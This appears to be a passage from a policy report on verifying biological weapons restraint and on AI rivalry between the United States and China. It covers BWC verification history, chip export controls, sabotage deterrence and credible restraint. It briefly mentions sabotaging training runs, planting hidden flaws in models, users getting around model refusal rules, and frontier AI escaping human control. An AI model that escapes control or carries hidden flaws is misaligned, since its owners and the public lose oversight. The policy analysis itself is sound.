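After Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violations, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to any nonmilitary biological site. Western teams went to several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of those plants during the Second World War to make germ weapons, so it could still draw suspicion after decades of making antibiotics. The next step was access to military laboratories, but Russia never opened its own, and the visits ended.

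The visits were much better at raising suspicion than at removing it. The Western visitors recognized what they saw largely because a defector had prepared them, and a team without that help might have accepted the official explanations. There was no equivalent evidence for the Soviet visitors to find in America, but their government could ignore their reports.

### What the experts concluded in 1993

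BWC members asked a group of government experts whether the treaty could have a verification system. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring of a site. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

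According to the BWC Special Conference (1994), delegations generally saw the experts' report as a good basis for further work, but technical questions remained about which agents, types and quantities would matter. Without an answer on quantities, an inspector who found a kilogram of an agent could not say whether it was too much. One delegation told the conference that the experts had proved that states could deter violations at a reasonable cost, which was a stronger claim than the experts had made.

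Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have studied the science of verification together only once, according to CBW Events, which has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades. They did so before scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, so their assessment is older than most of modern genetics.

### The protocol the United States rejected

In 1995 an Ad Hoc Group open to all BWC members began negotiating a binding protocol, but after two years they had settled little. A 1997 draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) asked each state to submit a first declaration within 60 days, but both the number and the word "verification" were in square brackets, which mark text that not everyone accepts.

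By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text with four main parts:

- States would declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefense laboratories and vaccine plants.
- A new organization would visit some declared sites at random and others to clear up questions.
- A state could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.
- The hosts could limit what visitors saw, to protect commercial and military secrets.

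The United States rejected the draft protocol that July, for three main reasons. American officials said that it would not detect or deter cheating, because a country could hide a weapons program at an undeclared site or pass it off as legitimate work at a declared one. They thought the visits would put biodefense and trade secrets at risk. They also feared that other members would use the protocol to attack export controls.

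Supporters conceded that visitors might fail to recognize a weapons program, but said the declarations would still make cheating harder. A state with a secret plant would have to either declare it and accept visits or leave it off the list. If someone later found the undeclared plant, the omission would itself be a violation, whatever the plant was for. This was the best argument for the protocol, because declarations would make proving a violation depend less on proving intent.

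Supporters answered concerns about secrets by pointing to the chemical industry, which had accepted inspections under similar safeguards. Biotechnology companies had more to lose from a single sample, however, which weakened the comparison. On export controls, supporters said members could still refuse a sale. Critics also complained that American negotiators had spent years narrowing the visits, partly at the request of drug companies, and then faulted the text for being too weak.

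The protocol would probably not have exposed a program as well guarded as the Soviet one. But the Soviet government would have had to declare dozens of large sites or hide them, and a defector could have proved a violation simply by showing that a hidden site should have been declared. Two months after the United States rejected the protocol, American newspapers disclosed its secret biodefense projects, and some critics suspected that Washington had also been shielding its own programs from scrutiny.

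### What a suspicious state can do now

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange declarations every year about their high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In practice these confidence-building measures are voluntary. In recent years only about half of the members have typically taken part, and nobody checks what they report.

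A state that suspects a violation has three main ways to complain, but none of them has settled a dispute about biological weapons.

| Route | What it allows | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation under Article V | A meeting at which members discuss an accusation | Cuba used it in 1997 and Russia in 2022, both against the United States. Neither meeting settled the matter. |
| Complaint under Article VI | A request for the UN Security Council to investigate | Russia made the first one in 2022. Two of the 15 council members voted for an investigation, three voted against, and ten abstained. |
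| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | An expert investigation of an alleged attack | It has investigated chemical attacks but never a biological one under its present rules. |

The UN Secretary-General can send investigators without a Security Council vote, so no country can veto the decision. But this mechanism covers only the use of a weapon, not its development. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked in October 2026 for a review of the mechanism's rules. The rules date from 1990, so there are good technical reasons to update them. But a review would also let governments that dislike the Secretary-General's independence try to reduce it.

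International health agencies can help explain a strange outbreak. *Compliance and Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, stresses that the World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health can only give their members information and do not decide whether a state has broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

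### The working group's last five days

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) returned to verification in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention in seven areas. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes another group rather than a verification system. This second group would spend about 20 days a year considering declarations, inspections, investigations and a possible new agency, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

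The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and its members arranged three more weeks of talks for 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the second of those weeks, in August. On the first morning, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks, and the chairman ended the meeting early so that they could decide whether they wanted to be serious. By the end of the week they had accepted 93.5 percent of the report, formally or informally, but all of it is provisional until they accept the whole report.

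Negotiators have now agreed on almost all the details of what the new verification group would discuss. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator found a compromise by following the structure of Article I. The group could discuss prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. This would put the question of quantities, which the experts left open in 1993, back on the agenda.

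The members had not settled whether any resulting measures could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. They also disagreed about export restrictions and about the extent to which later decisions should require consensus. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two countries that had objected to the report's general direction in recent sessions.

The working group's last session will run from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already privately wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That route would suit investigations of an attack, but not of a secret stockpile.

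If the report does pass, it will have taken members 60 working days and will not have given inspectors access to anything. It would still matter that the United States, Russia and Iran had agreed to discuss the details of verification again after 25 years.

### Trump's AI verification system

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Diplomats were surprised because Washington had avoided the subject since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia quickly called the idea brilliant.

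*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes what happened next. It appeared on The Trench, the blog of Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. The White House and the State Department published no plan, and the US delegation brought no paper to the working group that December. But Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned effective verification measures only at the end and did not connect them to AI.

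The US government does not appear to have published a plan or announced funding for the system since then. The proposal is better understood as a change in what an American president is willing to say about verification than as a project.

AI could still help to check restraint by combining several kinds of records, because a lot of relevant information is already public or commercially available. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, lists open-source methods and microbial forensics (tracing microbes in the laboratory) among the tools that negotiators in the 1990s may not have had.

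| Data | What could look suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | A country imports more growth medium, the food for microbes, than its known laboratories use | A new vaccine plant or a dealer's stock |
| Publications | A team of specialists suddenly stops publishing | Trade secrecy, retirement or lost funding |
| Satellite images | High-containment buildings appear at a closed military site | Biodefense |
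| Outbreak records | A rare disease appears in an unusual place or pattern | A natural outbreak or better testing |
| Genetic sequences | A sample contains engineered changes or matches a known laboratory strain | An accident or a contaminated sample |

Two historical cases suggest that publication and trade records can point to secret weapons work but may not be enough to prove it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on it in secret. In 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological agents. But the inspectors could demand documents and enter sites because Iraq had lost a war. Without that power, they would have had only evidence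 of suspicious purchases.

Suppose an AI system screened 10,000 sites, 5 of them illicit, and flagged 90 percent of the illicit ones and 2 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 204 sites, about 98 percent of them innocent. A government could use the list to decide where to point a satellite or which questions to ask, but a site's presence on the list would not justify an accusation.

It would also be hard to make the system as trustworthy as Trump promised. If the United States built it in secret, China could not tell whether the system judged American and Chinese laboratories by the same standard. Publishing the system would let a cheating state test its purchases and publications against it and adjust them until nothing was flagged. At the Geneva event, a representative of a nongovernmental organization asked how the Americans would show that the AI worked and keep others' confidence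 in it, but the speakers avoided the question.

Even a perfect record of a laboratory's equipment, staff and pathogens might not show whether its work is defensive or offensive. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that AI and new biotechnologies are making pathogen lists and site inspections less adequate. A designed agent might not be on any list, and a small team might make it in an ordinary laboratory. AI would be most useful for comparing what a state declares with what it visibly does, because other governments can check a contradiction between the two for themselves.

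### Lewis's objection to a new agreement

After American scientists announced in August 2026 that they had used AI to design working viruses, several people called for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers these calls disconnected from reality. He thinks an agreement would need a shared sense of danger like the one the Cuban missile crisis created, a shared belief that governments must act on it, and a small number of participants. He finds little sign of any of these. Russia's thinking is unclear. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development, and it may be tempted to negotiate if it thinks talks could slow the United States.

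Lewis also doubts that AI has changed the military case against biological weapons. AI makes sophisticated biological agents easier to design but no easier to use.

Some of his history is wrong. He writes that the United States bombed a Sudanese factory in 1998 over suspected biological weapons, but the suspected weapon was a nerve agent, which is chemical. He also claims that people have used biological weapons only in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001. The first mistake does not affect his argument, but the second makes these weapons look less usable than they are.

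His argument about participants is well supported. The working group needs the consent of every member, and it has taken four years to draft a plan for further discussion. His claim that China will not engage seriously on AI looks slightly weaker since the United States and China announced their dialogue in September, though that dialogue has not yet produced any limits.

The researchers who favor partial measures do not claim that the great powers are ready for a strict new treaty. UNIDIR proposes building up compliance monitoring gradually. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) expresses hope that BWC members will accept practical compromises, but adds that new bodies will matter only if they have money, expertise and political support. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants the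 measures to cover threats to crops, livestock and equipment, as well as those that AI makes possible.

Fluegel, of the Carnegie Endowment, would use Trump's remark as a political opening, though he does not expect AI to solve verification. The United States could give poorer countries American AI tools for biomedical research and preparing their declarations, which Trump might support because it would spread American technology. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading, and little has happened since to suggest he was wrong.

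Lewis's argument is persuasive when applied to a new agreement to limit AI, which would need trust that is missing. His conditions matter less for better declarations, which can help even when a government lies, because a false declaration gives spies, journalists and defectors a specific statement to disprove. Partial measures would be harmful if governments treated a completed declaration as proof of compliance and so spent less on intelligence or vaccines.

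### Making an attack traceable

A state can discourage the use of a secret stockpile without finding it, by getting better at tracing attacks to whoever carried them out. Biological weapons are attractive mainly because an attacker can deny having used them, so reliable tracing would remove much of their value.

Investigators would first examine where and when people fell ill. This pattern can show whether a disease spread naturally or came from one source, as the narrow strip of cases at Sverdlovsk did. Laboratories would then compare the microbe's genome with stored samples to find its closest relatives, and look for signs of engineering. Computer programs can often identify the laboratory that engineered a piece of DNA, but they were trained on data from laboratories that share their work openly, which a weapons laboratory would not do. Finally, tracing a strain or laboratory to the person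 who gave the order usually depends on intelligence gathering.

Deterrence can work even if investigators often fail to trace attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from an attack that nobody traces and loses 9 if the victim identifies it and retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attack is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, so the attacker should hold back when p is above 10 percent. But p is the chance that the victim becomes sure enough to retaliate. A government will not go to war over a 10 percent suspicion, and its own people and allies may want to see the evidence.

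Punishing a violation matters as much as proving it. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, British scientists identified a nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia based on that result and intelligence. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats within weeks, although Moscow denied responsibility. Two years later, someone used the same type of nerve agent on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain had persuaded its allies, but the expulsions were apparently too small a penalty to prevent another attack.

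Unlike inspection, attribution does not require the suspected state to open its laboratories. But it comes after people have fallen ill, and it does little to deter a group that wants credit for the attack or a government that expects to be destroyed anyway. An attacker might also use a strain from another country's laboratory to shift the blame.

A government accused by its enemy will say that the enemy invented the evidence. Findings by investigators from several countries, based on samples tested in more than one laboratory, would be harder to dismiss. The Secretary-General's mechanism could provide such a team. Updating its laboratory methods would therefore be worthwhile even if members cannot agree on anything else, as long as the Secretary-General can still start an investigation without the accused government's permission.

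## What a state can do when the other side cannot be checked

A government that cannot check whether its rival is holding back has options besides copying everything the rival might be doing. It can try to stay ahead and use part of its lead to be careful, or it can threaten to wreck a rival project that looks too dangerous. It can also try to convince the rival that it won't abuse its own power, or spend its money on defenses that don't threaten anyone. These options differ in how much the government stands to lose if the rival cheats, what the rival can learn from them, and whether they make war more likely.

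### Spending a lead on caution

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) summarizes the plan. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually countries including China would reach an international arrangement. Only the last stage needs Beijing's consent. Until then, Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). President Trump opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

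The American lead in AI may be more robust than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new outputs and methods to use. Gan's model, in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that stops, depends on the same effect.

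The method of slowing down matters too. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would also get their examples six months later, so the gap might not shrink. But the American companies would still be developing more capable models in private. Limiting their computing power would slow development itself and use up some of the lead. ChinaTalk argues that it probably wouldn't use up all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the previous one. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls back by only about 0.3 of a step.

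Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, that computing power can do the work of more researchers. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four companies split the American total equally, each would have only about 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project.

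A state that slows down on its own doesn't have to trust a rival to keep a promise, but it can misjudge its lead. Suppose the United States believes it is seven months ahead and has its companies pause development for four. If a secret Chinese project was really only three months behind and kept its pace, China would then be a month ahead. A country with many more chips could probably recover, unless the month was enough for China to do lasting damage.

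A large lead may also frighten the rival, even if the leading state means to use it for safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to become helpless has a reason to act before that happens. The leading state could reduce this danger by using the time its lead provides to prepare an agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures for rapid AI progress.

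### Chip controls in place of an agreement

Export controls can protect a lead without the rival's consent. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent such chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the Commerce Department, presents its November rule as a way to close that gap. The rule took effect on November 19, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

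- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.
- If a foreign data center starts serving such a customer later, it needs permission for chips it has already installed.
- Exporters have to find out whether the data center checks who owns its customers.

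Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licenses, because the chips might be passed on.

The limit on rented computing power equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. By a rough calculation, that many chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in two to five months, but they would be far too few to train a new frontier model. The rule also removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced it.

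Chip controls don't get rid of the verification problem. American officials no longer have to inspect data centers in China, but they have to trust that the operator of a data center in Malaysia knows who its customers are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that US lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation of chips diverted through such channels.

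Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Critics object that export controls on chips push China to race, because a country that is cut off has more reason to build its own industry and has to assume the worst about why it was cut off. Anthropic replies in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that selling chips would not divert China from pursuing self-reliance. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

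China already wanted its own chip industry when Washington imposed broad chip controls in 2022, having set up its first national chip fund in 2014. But the fund it started in 2024 was about as large as the two earlier ones combined. The controls probably slowed China's AI companies in the short run while giving its chipmakers more money and more guaranteed customers.

Chip controls send a hostile signal. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times read even Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The controls might also make a war over Taiwan slightly less damaging to China. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China would lose less from their destruction if it could not buy the chips.

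### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would have to expect them to disable its project before it was finished. The others could go through several stages:

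1. Spies read the developer's messages and get into its employees' phones and computers.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down the data center's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center or its power plant, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
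5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals can already do much of this, so the deterrent exists without a treaty. They say they are describing this deterrent and not recommending attacks. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance what they would respond to, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

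Sabotage does not require a state to trust its rival, but it does require good intelligence. A project hidden well enough to escape inspectors may escape saboteurs too.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects objections to the idea and the replies to them. One objection is that an AI project doesn't become intolerable at one obvious moment. A developer can add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war. The reply is that a vague limit can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but the possibility still makes it more careful. A rival could also show where its limit lies by starting with small attacks. That would not work with the secret sabotage in stage two, because engineers who blamed a failed training run on a software error would learn nothing about the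 rival's limit.

Attacks could also start a war. AI data centers serve both the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on one as the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk by developing more ways to disable an AI project through cyberattacks, so that states don't have to use missiles.

Even a small risk of war can make an attack unattractive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's project would end its independence, and considers nuclear war five times as bad as losing independence. An attack that was sure to stop the project would be worthwhile only if it had less than a 4 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

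A rival could protect its project by moving it underground or spreading it across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction, and insiders could still get in afterwards. These are good objections to burying one large project but weaker ones to spreading it out. Delaney adds that an attacker could plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and its owner might be afraid to use it in a war.

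Earlier attacks delayed nuclear programs but did not end them. The Stuxnet computer worm may have destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put many more people to work on a secret program.

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that this kind of deterrence will delay AI by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: 70 percent that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it will then attack effectively, and 60 percent that the United States will back down. These are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

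Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with protecting a lead. It works best if rivals can get into each other's AI projects, so Delaney suggests that its supporters might argue against the strongest cybersecurity. But a rival that can get in to damage a model may be able to steal it instead.

### Making restraint believable

A rival would have less reason for sabotage if it believed the leading state would not use AI to destroy it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. Their meaning of restraint is narrower than the usual one in arms control. The United States could still develop powerful AI and use it in many ways, but it would promise not to threaten other states' survival.

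The promise has to hold even after the United States has become much more powerful. A penalty that would hurt today might be trivial by then, and a later president might want different things. Patell and Guest use game theory to show why gestures that require sacrifice do not solve this problem.

Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate China. China therefore can't tell which kind of government it faces by seeing the United States make the gesture.

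A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking its word, so China does not need to know which kind of government it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would care less about its reputation abroad.

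| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI models | Developers train models to refuse to help destroy another state | Users can get around the rules, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model |
| More power for Congress | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | A short or secret attack could fall outside the law |
| Chips held abroad | The United States uses AI chips in a country that can destroy them if it breaks its promise | The United States might seize the chips, or be too rich to miss them |
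| Automatic penalty | Key military data centers lose power if sensors detect an American first strike | A false alarm could cripple the country's defenses |

The wording of a law would matter a great deal. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill on consulting Congress that covered combat operations if they involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end within an hour, so a law worded this way might not cover it. Patell and Guest consider the last two options in the table speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

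If China were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it, none of these measures would be likely to reassure it completely. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if China is unsure. It may doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it.

If China considers each of these 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, the danger is 12.5 percent. If American promises then halve China's estimate of how likely Washington is to use the power, the danger falls to about 6 percent. A government that would start a preventive war only above 10 percent would now wait. But if China were already certain of the first two, the same promises would reduce the danger only from 50 to 25 percent, still far above the 10 percent limit. If China expects to catch up eventually, the promises have to hold only until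 then.

A rival that cheats gains little from this promise itself, because the United States keeps its research and its weapons. Chips held in another country are an exception, since the United States could lose them if someone else acted in bad faith. Some measures could also be misread. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted special rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have some.

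Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do now that would bind it after it had gained such power. That is a strong objection to relying on promises alone, but a promise doesn't have to be certain to hold to make a rival less likely to attack. It would help if American leaders stopped describing AI as a contest that one country wins. Officials would also have to keep their intelligence agencies from contradicting them, as the FBI and CIA apparently contradicted Nixon on germ weapons.

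### Defenses that threaten no one

Vaccines, clean indoor air, patched software and secure communications with nuclear forces are useful whether or not the rival is cheating, and more useful if it is.

Missile defense shows why a defensive purpose is not enough to reassure the other side. Suppose B has 200 nuclear warheads and A can shoot down 20. If B attacks first, 180 get through, so the defense is nearly useless. If A attacks first and destroys 180 of the warheads on the ground, B can retaliate with only 20, and A can shoot down all of them. The defense helps A most if A attacks first, so B has good reason to fear it. The superpowers limited such defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002. When Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons in 2018, including the Poseidon underwater drone, he called them an answer to American missile defenses.

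One way to judge a defense is therefore to ask how much more it is worth to a state that attacks first than to one that does not. A vaccine that only one army has makes attacking first more attractive to that army's state, but offering the vaccine to other countries removes most of this advantage. Clean indoor air also protects against ordinary flu, so a government has reason to pay for it even if no enemy ever attacks.

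A state can reassure a rival by helping to repair software flaws it could have exploited. If the NSA reports a flaw to the manufacturer and the manufacturer publishes a patch, Chinese users can install it too. The United States has then given up a means of attack, and the patch gives China evidence of this. China still could not know how many other flaws the agency had kept secret.

Secure links between leaders and nuclear forces are perhaps the safest investment. They make it safer to wait during a crisis without helping anyone find or destroy the enemy's missiles. A suspicious rival could still see them as preparation for a long nuclear war.

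Almost none of these tools is purely defensive, but some are much less threatening than others. Engineers could also try to make weapons that work only for defense. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that would fire only after an enemy had attacked, an idea Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. But the owner might trick the sensors into detecting an attack that had not happened, or build other weapons without that restriction. A weapon that shuts down outside a fixed area would be easier to check, because its sensors would only need to detect its location.

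Defense has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on power grids and similar systems. They may be too pessimistic about masks and clean air, but neither would protect a state from a rival whose AI gave it overwhelming military power.

A state that follows this course gives up only capabilities that are useless or dangerous to itself. It can give up automated nuclear launch if it has a secure second strike, and it can give up contagious weapons that could infect its own people. It would usually keep AI for intelligence or drones, so the armed forces would still have most of what they want. Frontier AI is the hard case because a system that escaped human control would endanger its owner as much as anyone.

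Governments would have to decide how much of that danger to accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that any chance above three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. A government that applied anything close to Compton's standard would have reason to hold back its most advanced AI whatever its rival did.
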